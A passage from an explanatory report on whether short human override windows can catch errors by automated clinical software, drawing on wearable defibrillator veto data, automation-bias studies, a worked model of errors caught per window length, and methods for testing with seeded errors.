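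These clinicians ran out of time in only 8 of 816 decisions. They decided early and moved on. People responding to an override message could do the same and miss useful evidence that reaches the screen late. For example, a nurse who decides within five seconds that the low pressure looks real may already have turned away when the screen shows that someone has moved the bed.

In the same study, following every recommendation would have produced the right decision 75% of the time, while clinicians who had the recommendations were right between 64% and 68% of the time. As with the luggage screeners, people and software together did worse than the software alone. If pump software is more accurate than a hurried nurse, the nurse could override more correct doses than wrong ones, so a hospital needs to count both kinds of override.

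People also ignore good advice outside emergencies. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked on difficult diagnostic cases, some with access to the language model GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why the physicians gained so little. They may have asked poor questions, or rejected correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. GPT-4 is now several generations old, but a more accurate model would not necessarily help people who can't tell when to believe it.

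### What a countdown changes

The best-supported effect of a countdown is that people judge less well and search less thoroughly. The luggage experiments found this among novices, and the pathology experiment found slightly lower accuracy among experts working without AI. The evidence also suggests that a countdown can make experts give more weight to advice already in front of them. Nobody has shown that it makes clinicians abandon a correct judgement more often, although the pathology experiment was too small to rule that out.

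None of these experiments tested a sixty-second limit, so none of their error rates should be taken as the rate for a sixty-second window. The luggage screeners had between 4.5 and 10 seconds, the pathologists had 10, and the trauma clinicians had about 30 once a recommendation appeared. The experiments on mammograms and language-model advice did not test time pressure.

The shorter limits may still be relevant, because noticing and checking can leave a nurse only a few seconds of the minute to decide. How hurried the nurse feels will depend on both the time left and the time the judgement needs. Ten seconds is tolerable for estimating tumour cells, which pathologists normally do at a glance, but it could be far too short for working out why a blood pressure reading doesn't fit the patient.

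Rosbach and colleagues list the countdown as a weakness of their experiment, because pathologists at work feel pressure from the number of samples waiting, not from a timer on each one. The timer makes the experiment more relevant to override windows. But the pathologists had to give an estimate, whereas if a nurse is still undecided when the minute ends, the dose goes up. The log would look the same if the nurse had trusted the software, so a hospital would have to ask the nurses, or watch them in a simulation, to find out which had happened.

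## The wearable defibrillator, a medical device with a short veto

A wearable defibrillator is a vest that monitors the heart and gives an electric shock when its rhythm becomes dangerous. The wearer can veto the shock by pressing a button within about half a minute. Doctors prescribe the vest to people whose risk of sudden cardiac death may be temporary, such as those who have just had a heart attack, and to people waiting for an implanted defibrillator. *The wearable cardioverter-defibrillator*, by Reek, Burri and colleagues, cites a manufacturer's figure of more than 100,000 patients by 2013, so there is plenty of experience with a machine that treats people unless they object.

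The vest monitors the heart for two rhythms. In ventricular fibrillation, the heart quivers without pumping. The person passes out within seconds and usually dies unless a shock restores a normal rhythm. In ventricular tachycardia, the heart beats very fast. This can also kill, but some people stay awake through it, and it sometimes stops by itself.

### From the first fast beat to the shock

The older model is ZOLL's LifeVest. *High Incidence of Inappropriate Alarms in Patients with Wearable Cardioverter-Defibrillators* (Kovacs, Burri and colleagues, 2021) describes how it detects a rhythm. The newer model is Kestra's ASSURE. Its timings are in Innolitics' *ASSURE Wearable Cardioverter Defibrillator (WCD) System* (2021), which reproduces the US regulator's summary of the evidence.

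| Step | LifeVest | ASSURE |
|---|---|---|
| Software confirms the rhythm | About 15 seconds after it starts | 5 seconds after first detecting fibrillation, or 45 seconds after first detecting tachycardia |
| Wearer gets a warning | Vibration, a siren that gets louder, and a voice telling the wearer to press the buttons | Vibration, an alternating alarm, a flashing red light, and a voice announcing a shock |
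| Last seconds | Gel flows onto the skin to carry the current, and a voice warns bystanders | The voice counts down from three |
| Shock | Typically about 45 seconds after the rhythm starts | Within about 40 seconds of the start of fibrillation, or 80 seconds for tachycardia |
| How the wearer stops it | Holds down two buttons | Presses one button once |

ZOLL's *LifeVest Wearable Defibrillator Emergency Patient Management*, a sheet for ambulance crews, puts the time from detection to treatment at 25 to 60 seconds, depending on the rhythm and on whether the wearer presses the buttons. Doctors can adjust the delay, and Reek and colleagues give a range of 25 to 40 seconds for fibrillation and 60 to 180 seconds for tachycardia. The Japanese centre in *Clinical outcomes during and after wearable cardioverter defibrillator use in Japanese patients* usually chose the shortest setting for each.

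The wearer gets only part of this time. With the LifeVest's typical timing, about 30 of the 45 seconds remain when the vibration starts. With the ASSURE, at most 35 seconds remain after the confirmation period, whichever rhythm it detects. The software therefore uses all of the extra 40 seconds that the ASSURE allows for tachycardia to check whether the rhythm stops before alerting the wearer.

The LifeVest's software also keeps analysing the heartbeat during the alarm. If the heart rate falls below the threshold for a few seconds, the software delays the shock. If the rate stays low, the software cancels the alarm, so a false alarm can end without the wearer doing anything.

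The LifeVest's two buttons are on opposite sides of a monitor worn at the waist. The wearer has to press both at once and keep holding them. If the wearer lets go while the dangerous rhythm continues, the warnings resume and lead to a shock. This protects someone who is awake when the alarm starts but then faints and releases the buttons.

The ASSURE has a single button, and one press cancels the shock. Kestra's *ASSURE Wearable Defibrillator Patient Handbook* tells wearers to press again if the alert returns. One press is easier for a frightened person, but someone who faints just after pressing may have to wait through another round of detection and warning. The spoken messages before a shock warn people not to touch the patient but don't mention the button, so the wearer has to remember from training to press it.

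### Who received shocks and who stopped them

*Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions* (De Sensi, Baratta and Limbruno, 2026) reviews the main studies, including VEST, a randomised trial in people who had recently had a heart attack. *Experience With the Wearable Cardioverter-Defibrillator in Patients at High Risk* (Wäßnig, Günther and colleagues, 2016) covers every German wearer in the manufacturer's registry from April 2010 to October 2013. *Protected risk stratification with the wearable cardioverter-defibrillator* covers the WEARIT-II-Europe registry. People in these studies typically wore the defibrillator for two to three months.

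| Group | Wearers | Received an appropriate shock | Received an inappropriate shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| VEST trial, device group | 1,524 | 20 (1.3%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| German registry, 2010 to 2013 | 6,043 | 94 (1.6%) | 26 (0.4%) |
| SCD-PROTECT, a later German study | 19,598 | 1.3% | 105 (0.5%) |
| WEARIT-France | 1,157 | 18 (1.6%) | 8 (0.7%) |
| WEARIT-II-Europe | 781 | 10 (1.3%) | 2 (0.3%) |
| One Hamburg heart centre, 2014 to 2020 | 436 | 0 | 0 |

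A shock is appropriate if it is given for ventricular tachycardia or fibrillation. It doesn't always save a life, because some of these rhythms would have stopped by themselves and some patients die anyway. In VEST, 6 of the 20 people who received appropriate shocks had died by 90 days. The trial did not show that the vest reduced sudden deaths, so doctors still disagree about who should wear one. The veto could work well even if the vest saves few lives.

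Many wearers use the veto. In the German registry, 70 wearers pressed the buttons during 242 episodes of genuine ventricular tachycardia, all of which ended without a shock, some after more than eight minutes. In WEARIT-II-Europe, 22 of the 781 wearers (2.8%) stopped 47 shocks, while 12 wearers received one. About half of the 47 episodes were ventricular tachycardia, and the rest were fast rhythms from the heart's upper chambers, which the vest is not meant to shock. The Swiss registry that Kovacs and colleagues studied had 111 confirmed episodes of ventricular tachycardia or fibrillation among 456 wearers. Wearers stopped the shock in 89 episodes and received one in 17.

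In many of these cases, the wearer was right to refuse the shock even though the software had identified the rhythm correctly. The vest measures the heart's electrical activity, which doesn't show whether enough blood is reaching the brain, but the wearer's ability to press the buttons does. The figures may slightly overstate how well the veto works, because someone who held the buttons, fainted and then received a shock would be counted among the shocks.

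### Why some people did not press

Wäßnig and colleagues sorted the 26 inappropriate shocks in the German registry by cause. Ten wearers had a fast rhythm from the upper chambers of the heart. In 13 cases, the vest misclassified the signal and the wearer did not press the buttons. Electrical noise caused eight of these errors, a lost signal caused one, and in the other four the software counted parts of a normal heartbeat as extra beats. In another case, the alarm sounded and the patient did not respond. The last two wearers had no heartbeat, and the vest probably detected small fluctuations in a flat trace as fibrillation. Neither could have used a veto, and one of them died, although the medical staff attributed the death to the stopped heart.

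It is much less clear why the conscious wearers didn't press the buttons. Wäßnig and colleagues refer to a "patient decision" not to interrupt the shock, but not pressing them doesn't show that the wearer decided anything. The wearer could have been asleep, confused, or unable to find the buttons. ZOLL's staff spoke to the patients or their doctors after each shock, but the published results don't break down the reasons.

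Two early studies of the ASSURE give some idea of how often people miss an alarm. Investigators set off shock alarms at random times while people slept or went about their day, and counted an alarm as missed if the person did not press the button within 20 seconds. The upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the proportion of missed alarms was 23.1%. The true rate is probably lower, but these people had the button on their own shoulder strap and knew they were testing a defibrillator, so a hospital would need a good reason to expect a nurse in another room to miss fewer alarms.

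### Many alarms for each shock

Most alarms are false. *Prevention of Early Sudden Cardiac Death after Myocardial Infarction* reports that 72% of the people in VEST's device group had at least one alarm, and that the group had 57,451 alarms in total, or about 38 per person. Only 29 people in the trial received a shock. In the paper's own group of 105 Austrian wearers, 97.5% of the 2,788 automatic alarms were inappropriate. At the Hamburg centre, cardiologists checked 3,135 alarms and confirmed a dangerous type of rhythm in only 38, and all 38 episodes were brief.

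A few wearers get most of the alarms. In Switzerland, the median was 3 alarms per wearer a month and the mean was 24. Almost 29% of wearers had none, while 11% had at least one a day. Obese wearers were more likely to have frequent alarms, possibly because the electrodes made poorer contact with their skin.

These alarms can disturb wearers even when no shock follows. *False Alarms in Wearable Cardioverter Defibrillators* found 3,019 false alarms among 78 of 134 wearers, and warns that they can interrupt sleep and cause anxiety. Kovacs and colleagues cite a small survey in which 48% of wearers reported disturbed sleep and 29% feared a shock, though 64% said the vest made them feel safe. Fear was more common among those with frequent alarms.

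In a Swiss study, people who had three or more alarms a month wore the vest for just under 21 hours a day, as long as people who had fewer. Hospital staff, by contrast, often learn to ignore alarms that need no action. A likely reason for the difference is that a wearer who ignores a false alarm may get a painful shock within seconds, whereas a nurse who ignores a wrong dose may never find out. The study did not measure whether wearers became slower to respond to alarms.

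The ASSURE appears to have far fewer false alarms than the LifeVest. In a study of 130 people, it would have sounded three false alarms in 3,501 days of wear. The investigators' statistical model put the rate at 0.00075 a day, or one every 1,333 days, which they compared with 0.29 a day for the LifeVest. The ASSURE's alarms were switched off and the study only recorded when they would have sounded, so it didn't test how wearers would respond. It does show that a delay before the alarm can greatly reduce how often it sounds. The software began recording 163 suspicious episodes, but only four lasted long enough to trigger an alarm, and one of those was genuine.

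The regulator's summary estimates the rate of inappropriate shocks with a simple product:

false alarms per day × share of alarms the wearer misses = inappropriate shocks per day

For the ASSURE, this is 0.00075 × 0.231, or about 0.00017 inappropriate shocks a day, which is one in roughly 16 years of wear. The same calculation with the LifeVest's 0.29 false alarms a day gives about two inappropriate shocks a month per wearer. The observed rate in the German registry was about a thousand times lower, at 2.3 per 100 years of wear.

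The product is too high partly because many false signals end before the shock, whether or not the wearer responds. In Switzerland, 72% of alarms came from signals shorter than 30 seconds. The veto alone therefore can't explain the low rate of inappropriate shocks. The product is probably also too high because wearers miss fewer alarms than the 23.1% limit implies.

Waiting can be useful even when nobody can veto the device's decision. De Sensi and colleagues describe PREPARE, a study of 700 people with implanted defibrillators, in which doctors set the devices to monitor a fast rhythm for longer before acting. In the first year, 9% of patients received shocks, compared with 17% under the usual settings, and fainting from dangerous rhythms did not increase. Some low blood pressure readings would also correct themselves if the pump software waited, but waiting sixty seconds does not correct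 a wrong reading from a misplaced sensor.

### What makes half a minute enough

The wearer holds the veto and is always with the device. The wearer feels it vibrate against the body, and doesn't have to hear an alarm through a wall, finish helping someone else or walk to a screen. In the invented case, forty of the sixty seconds passed before the nurse turned round.

The vest can work only while the patient is wearing it. Of the 48 people in the VEST trial's device group who died, only 12 were wearing it when they died or when the event that led to their death occurred. People who kept using the vest wore it for about 23 hours a day, but many stopped using it before the trial ended.

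The check also takes almost no time. The wearer only has to be conscious and remember the button, and doesn't have to read a heart trace or decide whether the software is right about the rhythm. This makes the check easier than any of the hospital examples. The noradrenaline check takes longer, and it works only if the nurse thinks of the sensor.

A person in ventricular fibrillation can't hold a button down for long, so a wearer who holds the buttons almost certainly doesn't need a shock at that moment. ZOLL calls the alarm a "consciousness test" for this reason. By contrast, a nurse who presses "hold" on an automated decision shows only that they disagree with it, and they could be wrong.

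Silence is also evidence that the person needs the shock. Someone in cardiac arrest will always be silent, while someone who gets a false alarm will be silent at most about 23% of the time, based on the ASSURE tests. By this rough calculation, silence is at least four times as likely when the person needs the shock.

A nurse's silence is much weaker evidence that a dose is correct. Suppose, based on response times in the Philadelphia intensive care unit, that a nurse misses the window three times out of four whatever the software proposes, and otherwise stops every wrong dose and no correct ones. Silence would then follow 100% of correct proposals and 75% of wrong ones, so it would be only 1.3 times as likely when the dose was correct. That is almost no information, even though the example assumes that a nurse who arrives in time never makes a mistake.

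Giving a shock by default suits wearers who can't respond. Without a shock, a person in fibrillation will probably die within minutes. An unnecessary shock is painful and frightening, and the regulator's summary lists a fatal rhythm as a possible effect. However, Wäßnig and colleagues linked no deaths to inappropriate shocks in people whose hearts were still beating. With noradrenaline, the patient might need the dose or be harmed by it, and a nurse's absence doesn't make either more likely.

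A pump giving a strong opioid could come closer to the defibrillator. If the patient's breathing seemed too slow, the pump would ask the patient to press a button, and would pause the drug if sixty seconds passed without a response. This window would be far easier to justify than the same one for noradrenaline, because the patient is there to answer, the check is easy, and a patient who has had too much of the drug is likely to be too drowsy to respond. A patient who was merely asleep would lose some pain relief, but that is usually a much smaller harm than stopped breathing.

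### Where the veto breaks down

A sleeping wearer can receive a shock for a false alarm. The ASSURE tests included sleep, but the missed-alarm figure combines sleeping and waking, so the rate of missed alarms at night could be higher than 23%. Wearers can also miss an alert while awake. Kestra warns that a motorcycle, boat or riding lawnmower can make enough noise or vibration to hide one.

Other people can defeat the test by pressing the buttons. A relative who hears the siren may want to spare the wearer a shock, particularly if the wearer seems asleep. If the wearer is really unconscious, the vest still counts the press as a sign that the wearer is awake and withholds the treatment. ZOLL and Kestra both insist that only the patient should press. The LifeVest gives some protection because a bystander would have to keep holding both buttons, but a single press on the ASSURE cancels a shock.

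No one seems to have published a count of how often bystanders press the buttons. Kestra tested the ASSURE with 54 people, including 19 caregivers and 18 bystanders, and according to the regulator's summary, users understood the instructions. A test of that size could easily miss a rare but fatal mistake, and people may behave differently when somebody they love has collapsed.

The veto also depends on the wearer's ability to understand and act. A person with dementia might not know what the siren means, and a person with weak hands might not be able to hold two buttons. A fast heart rhythm can leave someone awake but too dizzy or confused to respond. For these people, not pressing the buttons doesn't show that they are unconscious, and the device could shock them while they are awake and can feel it.

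Doctors try to avoid this by choosing wearers carefully. Reek and colleagues say that about 5% of people prescribed the vest turn out to be unable to handle it safely. Training can take an hour or more, and ZOLL's staff contact the wearer again within a few days. The ASSURE study excluded anyone whose mental or physical limitations would keep them from using the device as intended. The good results therefore come mainly from people whom doctors and investigators expected to be able to respond.

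A hospital can select and train its nurses in the same way, but a nurse's ability to respond changes from minute to minute, depending on what other patients need.

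## Calculating and testing whether a window is long enough

Although a nurse's attention varies from minute to minute, a hospital can estimate how often an override window will work before installing it. The hospital first estimates how many checks would finish before the window closes, then how many errors those checks would stop. The input values below are invented for illustration, guided by the evidence on noticing and checking, and a hospital should replace each with its own measurement.

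### How many checks finish in time

Suppose a nurse takes 15 seconds to notice the message and a median of 90 seconds to check it and press "hold". Most checks will take a minute or two, but a few will take far longer because the nurse has to search the chart or ring somebody. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, has this shape. If sigma, the number that sets its spread, is 0.6, about two-thirds of checks take between 49 and 164 seconds.

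share of checks finished = Φ( ln( (window − noticing time) ÷ median check time ) ÷ sigma )

Here ln is the natural logarithm and Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. In a spreadsheet, the formula for a sixty-second window is NORM.S.DIST(LN((60-15)/90)/0.6,TRUE). The nurse has 45 seconds left, which is half the median check time. The logarithm of 0.5 is −0.69, and dividing by 0.6 gives −1.16. About 12% of the curve lies below that point, so about one check in eight finishes in time.

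The same formula can give the window needed for a chosen share of checks. For 90%, the point on the curve is 1.28:

window = 15 + 90 × e^(0.6 × 1.28) ≈ 209 seconds

If a hospital set the window by adding the noticing time to the median check time, it would choose 105 seconds, and half of the checks would still be unfinished when the window closed. Noticing can also use up most of a short window. The nurse who turned round after forty seconds has twenty left, and fewer than 1% of checks would finish in that time.

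In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on AI systems that write, defend and attack software, Ghanem (2026) proposes comparing the decision window with the time a competent person needs for a review. If the window is shorter, he argues, the organisation should either let the machine act only within limits set in advance or not automate the action. The sixty-second window fails this test because a typical nurse needs 105 seconds. A window of 105 seconds would pass, but it would still be too short for half of the checks.

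### How many errors the checks stop

A finished check is only one of the things that have to happen before a nurse stops a wrong dose:

errors caught = errors × P(notices) × P(tries to check) × P(finishes) × P(recognises and stops the error)

P means probability, and each one applies only to cases that got through the step before. Suppose the software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong. Nurses notice 60% of the messages in time to do anything, try to check half of those, finish 12% of the checks they start, and recognise and stop the error in 70% of the checks they finish:

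20 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.12 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5

With a sixty-second window, nurses therefore catch about one error in every 2,000 recommendations and miss about 39. With a 209-second window, which is long enough for 90% of checks to finish, they catch 7.6 errors in every 2,000.

Nurses will also stop some doses that were right. Suppose 3% of finished checks on correct recommendations end in a wrong override. Of the 980 correct recommendations, nurses would then block about 1.1 (980 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.12 × 0.03) with the sixty-second window and 7.9 with the 209-second window.

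| Window | Checks finished | Errors caught, out of 20 | Correct actions blocked, out of 980 | Total delay to correct actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 s | 12% | 0.5 | 1.1 | 16 hours |
| 90 s | 38% | 1.6 | 3.4 | 25 hours |
| 120 s | 60% | 2.5 | 5.3 | 33 hours |
| 209 s | 90% | 3.8 | 7.9 | 57 hours |
| 300 s | 97% | 4.1 | 8.6 | 82 hours |
| No limit | 100% | 4.2 | 8.8 | |

Even with unlimited time, nurses would catch only 4.2 of the 20 errors, because they don't notice some messages, don't check others, and misjudge some of those they do check. Extending the window past about three minutes would add delay and catch few more errors.

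The table also shows about 2.1 wrong overrides for each error caught, whatever the length of the window. The window's length affects both numbers through the share of checks finished, which cancels out when one is divided by the other:

wrong overrides per error caught = (980 × 0.03) ÷ (20 × 0.7) = 2.1

The window therefore helps patients only if a missed error does more than 2.1 times as much harm as a blocked correct action, before counting the harm from delay. If a missed error is ten times as harmful, lengthening the window from 60 to 209 seconds makes it about seven times as useful. If it is only 1.5 times as harmful, the 60-second window leaves patients worse off than no window, and the 209-second window is worse still.

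The harm from wrongly blocking an action depends partly on what the software does next. If the pump proposes the noradrenaline again after two minutes, a patient who needed it has had a short spell of low blood pressure. If "hold" stops the pump from proposing it again until the next shift, the same mistake could be fatal.

Delay is harder to weigh because adding up the hours treats all delays alike. A thousand one-minute delays might harm nobody, while a single delay of three and a half minutes could kill a patient whose blood pressure is collapsing. In a veto window where nobody can approve early, every correct action waits until the end. A 60-second window causes more than 30 hours of waiting for each error caught, compared with about 13 hours at 120 seconds and 15 at 209. The shortest window in the table is therefore the worst by total waiting per error caught, because patients wait and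 almost no reviewer finishes a check in time.

### Changing the inputs

The time a typical check takes is one of the two inputs that affect the results most. If it were 30 seconds instead of 90, 75% of checks would finish within 60 seconds, and nurses would catch 3.2 errors and block 6.6 correct actions. They would catch nearly as many errors as they would with the slower check and a 209-second window, with less than a third of the delay.

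The other input is the software's error rate. If the software is wrong once in 400 times instead of once in 50, 1,000 recommendations include 2.5 errors instead of 20, and 997.5 correct actions that could be blocked instead of 980. The number of wrong overrides per error caught rises from 2.1 to 17. A veto window that was worth having when a hospital bought the software may therefore do more harm than good after an upgrade, even if the nurses behave as they did before.

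The 3% rate of wrong overrides is a guess, and the real rate could be higher where the software chooses better than the nurses do. *Software-guided versus nurse-directed blood glucose control in critically ill patients* (Dubois, Van Herpe and colleagues, 2017) tested software that recommends insulin doses in intensive care. The typical patient's blood glucose was in the target range 67% of the time with the software and 47% of the time when nurses chose the doses. Nurses had to confirm every recommended dose and could overrule it. When software does this much better on average, overruling it may well replace a good dose with a worse one, unless the nurse knows something the software doesn't. The trial used a consent arrangement, so it can't show how often nurses would wrongly overrule the software in a veto window.

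### What the multiplication assumes

Multiplying the average probabilities gives the right answer only if the steps are independent. For example, the messages nurses notice must be no easier to check than the rest. On a real ward the steps are probably not independent, because on a busy night a nurse will notice messages later, check them more slowly and be more inclined to skip the check.

Ghanem gives a formula for a similar problem, based on earlier work by Eckhardt and Lee on programs that fail together. In terms of the pump, it is:

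errors that get through = software's average error rate × nurse's average miss rate + covariance

The covariance is positive if the software tends to be wrong in the same situations in which nurses tend to miss its errors. Suppose there are two equally common situations. In the easy one, the software is wrong 1% of the time and nurses miss 20% of its errors. In the hard one, perhaps because the sensor is in the wrong place, the software is wrong 3% of the time and nurses miss 80% of its errors. Multiplying the averages (2% and 50%) gives 10 missed errors per 1,000 recommendations. The true figure is 13, because most of the errors occur in the situation where nurses are more likely to miss them.

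The constant ratio of 2.1 also depends on checks taking equally long whether the recommendation is right or wrong. In the experiment by Wysocki and colleagues, clinicians took longer to disagree with the software than to agree. If checks took a median of 120 seconds on wrong recommendations and 90 on correct ones, a sixty-second window would produce 5.1 wrong overrides per error caught, and a 209-second window would produce 2.4. A longer window would then improve the ratio, and a short one would be even worse than in the table.

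The calculation also assumes that nurses who run out of time let the dose go ahead. Some might press "hold" to be safe, which would stop more errors but also block more correct doses. It assumes, too, that people check as often in a long window as in a short one, although they may delay checking if they think they have time. Because of these assumptions, the calculation is better at ruling out a window that is far too short than at proving that a window is long enough, which a hospital has to test with real staff.

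### Testing with seeded errors

The most useful measure is how many wrong actions people stop before those actions take effect. For the pump, this means checking whether the dose changed. If a nurse spots the misplaced sensor but presses "hold" at 63 seconds, the patient has already started to receive the extra drug. This measure follows from Gaube and colleagues' definition of effective oversight, which is based on how far oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

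Simulation is the safest place to start, since a missed error harms nobody. Many hospitals have a practice copy of their record system. Wyatt, Freedman and colleagues (2020), in *Computer‐based simulation to reduce EHR‐related chemotherapy ordering errors*, used one called "Playground" at the Mayo Clinic to count how many ordering risks each clinician found and dealt with. A simulation of a veto window also has to include the ordinary workload, because a nurse who is watching the pump for a message will notice it in a second or two. In a fair test, the nurse has the usual number of patients, drugs to draw up and relatives asking questions, and the test runs at night as well as by day.

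Stephenson, Gorsuch and colleagues (2014) report a test of this kind in *Participation in EHR based simulation improves recognition of patient safety issues*. They created records for two fictional intensive care patients in their hospital's record system and planted 14 safety problems in each, such as an antibiotic dose that was wrong for the patient's kidneys. Each of 116 trainee doctors had ten minutes to review a record before presenting the case. On average, they recognised about 39% of the problems.

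The doctors also improved between tests. After each session, the investigators showed them what they had missed and how to find it. When 25 of them came back at least a week later for the other patient, their average catch rate rose from about 40% to 63%. That is good news for training, but a hospital that tests the same few nurses repeatedly will measure a catch rate that the rest of the staff can't match.

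Rare errors are harder to catch than common ones. The best evidence is *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013). Over nine months, the researchers added 100 old mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, to the normal screening workload of a hospital practice with 14 radiologists. This raised the share of images with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising an inserted case. They missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 images in a three-hour laboratory session, where half of the images showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers.

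The clinic and the laboratory differed in other ways, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. But the radiologists had more reason to be careful in the clinic, where they thought the patients were real. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six radiologists in the laboratory, so those seven were clearly visible. *The message matters* cites many laboratory experiments in which people also missed more targets as the targets became rarer.

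A simulation in which half of the pump's messages are wrong will therefore probably overstate how many errors nurses catch on the ward. But making errors realistically rare requires a much longer test. If one message in 400 is wrong, a test with 60 errors needs 24,000 messages. Even at one in 100, it needs 6,000, which would take 300 hours at 20 messages an hour. A hospital might instead run a short simulation with frequent errors and treat the result as the best that nurses are likely to do. If they catch too few errors even then, the hospital doesn't need to run the longer test.

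Seeding errors into real care gets around the rarity of real errors, but it requires a safeguard for patients. Evans and colleagues gave their inserted cases fictitious names and kept them out of the official reports. A radiologist who tried to file an abnormal report on one learned that it was a test. Seeding errors into a pump's operation is much harder to make safe because a real patient is attached. The hospital could prevent the pump from carrying out the seeded change, but a nurse who believed a false message about low pressure might still give the patient fluid. Seeding errors is more practical where the test patients can be invented, as in a pharmacist's queue of orders.

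Seeded errors also have to look like real ones. Many countries require airports to project recorded X-ray images of weapons onto images of passengers' bags, partly to identify security officers who miss too many. According to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, some of these images look unrealistic, which could make the system less effective. Someone at the pump might likewise realize that a low pressure reading was seeded if the waveform beside it looked healthy.

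Realistic seeded errors can still make a poor test, because investigators tend to plant errors they can think of, and nurses can probably think of those too. Ghanem suggests comparing how often people miss the software's own errors with how often they miss errors seeded independently. In the example with the two situations, nurses miss 65% of the software's errors but would miss only 50% of errors seeded equally in both, a ratio of 1.3. A ratio above 1 means the seeded test is too easy. The simplest remedy is to seed some errors the software has made.

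A test also needs correct recommendations, so that the hospital can count wrong overrides. Evans and colleagues included 50 normal mammograms for this purpose, and the radiologists in the clinic wrongly reported 20% of them as abnormal.

### How many seeded errors are enough

A perfect score in a small test is weaker evidence than it looks. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons a rule for complications they have not yet seen. If an event has occurred in none of *n* cases, and *n* is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its true rate is about 3 ÷ *n*.

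If nurses stop all 60 seeded errors, the true miss rate could still be about 5%, because nurses who miss 5% of errors have a 0.95^60 chance, or about 4.6%, of catching 60 in a row. To lower that 5% limit to 1%, nurses would have to catch 300 out of 300.

Showing that a window is too short takes far fewer seeded errors than showing that it is long enough. If six of the first ten go unstopped, the hospital can be 95% confident that the true miss rate is above 30%. In the illustrative calculation, nurses with a sixty-second window would stop only one or two of 60 errors, so the hospital would see the problem on the first morning.

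The rule assumes that the 60 results are independent, which they won't be if a few nurses produce them all. A common correction divides the number of errors by 1 + (errors per nurse − 1) × correlation, where the correlation measures how alike one nurse's results are. If five nurses each see 12 errors and the correlation is 0.2, the 60 errors are equivalent to about 19 independent ones. Even with a perfect score, the true miss rate could then be as high as about 15%. Testing 60 nurses once each is better, if the hospital has that many.

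The 5% limit can also mislead if a hospital uses it as the expected miss rate in the yield calculation. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using an upper limit to be conservative may backfire in later predictions and decisions. For example, a hospital comparing two windows with perfect scores would favour the one it had tested more, even if it had no other reason to think that window safer.

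Winkler and colleagues would use a Bayesian method, which starts from a range of plausible miss rates (the prior) and updates it with the test data. The result depends on the prior, even when the prior is meant to express no opinion. After 60 catches in a row, one standard prior of this kind gives an expected miss rate of 1.6%, and another gives 0.8%. A hospital testing an override window has good reason to start with an opinion, because nurses and doctors have missed far more than 5% of signals or errors in many studies of alarms, alerts and wrong advice. If staff get a perfect score in a simulation, the hospital should ask whether the simulation was too easy.

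### What an override rate can show

Once a window is in use, the override rate is the easiest number to collect, but it is one of the hardest to interpret because it doesn't show how many errors were missed. In the illustrative calculation with a sixty-second window, nurses miss almost all the errors. They stop 0.5 wrong actions and 1.1 correct ones in every 1,000, an override rate of 0.16%. A hospital whose software is wrong only 1.6 times in 1,000 would report the same monthly rate if its nurses stopped every error and never blocked a correct dose.

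Published override rates for insulin software vary widely. In *Glucose control in intensive care*, nurses at two hospitals overruled 59 of 3,285 recommended doses, or 1.8%. They lowered the dose in 54 cases and raised it in five, and one of the main reasons was unease about the proposed dose. In *Second pilot trials of the STAR-Liege protocol for tight glycemic control*, nurses using different software overrode 23 of 194 recommendations, or 12%. We can't tell whether the second program was worse, or its nurses more alert, without knowing how many of the recommendations were wrong.

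A low override rate also doesn't prove that nurses trust the software. In the first of these studies, 94% of the nurses who answered a questionnaire in Graz rated the software's efficacy favourably, compared with 11% in Zurich, yet the two hospitals overruled it at similar rates. Only 18 of the 64 nurses in Zurich replied, and they may have been the unhappiest, but nobody could have detected even their unhappiness from the override rate.

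Ghanem recommends comparing the override rate with the software's measured error rate, and says that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors "is not reviewing". That is too harsh on a nurse who has seen only a few recommendations. If the software is wrong once in 400 times, a nurse has a 78% chance of seeing no errors in 100 recommendations, and a 5% chance of seeing none in about 1,200. A hospital should therefore compare the rates for a whole unit before judging any individual.

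Record access logs can help separate unread messages from those that people read and agreed with. Amroze, Field and colleagues (2019), in *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs*, followed what primary care doctors in Massachusetts did after opening messages about the medicines of newly discharged patients. The messages themselves contained little information, so doctors who wanted to know more had to open another part of the record. They did this immediately for 208 of the 616 messages the investigators could track, or about a third. The rate was 55% for messages that recommended a change of medicine and 28% for those that only gave information.

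For a veto window, the log should at least distinguish whether somebody pressed "hold", opened the message and let the action through, or never opened the message before the window expired. In the last case, no person reviewed the treatment. If half of a unit's windows end this way, the hospital knows without running an experiment that P(notices) is at most about 0.5. Dwell time gives some idea of what happened when somebody did open the message, but a log can't record that a nurse glanced at the sensor from the end of the bed.

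None of these measures shows whether the final decision was right. To check that, a hospital can ask clinicians to review a sample of past cases without telling them what the software proposed or whether anyone stopped the action. The sample has to include actions that went ahead. In *The Medical AI Safety Checklist Clinicians Need*, a physician's guide, Caplan makes the same point about accepted and rejected advice.

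Suppose nurses stopped 2 of 1,000 actions. The reviewers examine both and find that one was an error and one was correct. They also examine 150 of the 998 actions that went ahead and find three errors. At that rate, there would be about 20 errors among the 998, so nurses caught roughly one error in 21. This estimate is very uncertain because the sample contained only three errors, and the number missed could be from about 4 to nearly 60. It is still far more informative than the override rate of 0.2%, which doesn't measure how many errors nurses missed.

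Unlike testing with seeded errors, blinded review is limited by what the record contains. Nobody recorded that the bed had moved, so a mean pressure of 50 followed by more noradrenaline would look like good care to the reviewers.

### Cut-offs for review time

Some compliance guidance treats a short review as a warning sign in itself. One suggestion is to flag any reviewer who consistently takes less than 60 seconds per case, with different limits for simple and complex cases. Another is to lock the "accept" button for 15 to 60 seconds so that reviewers can't approve immediately.

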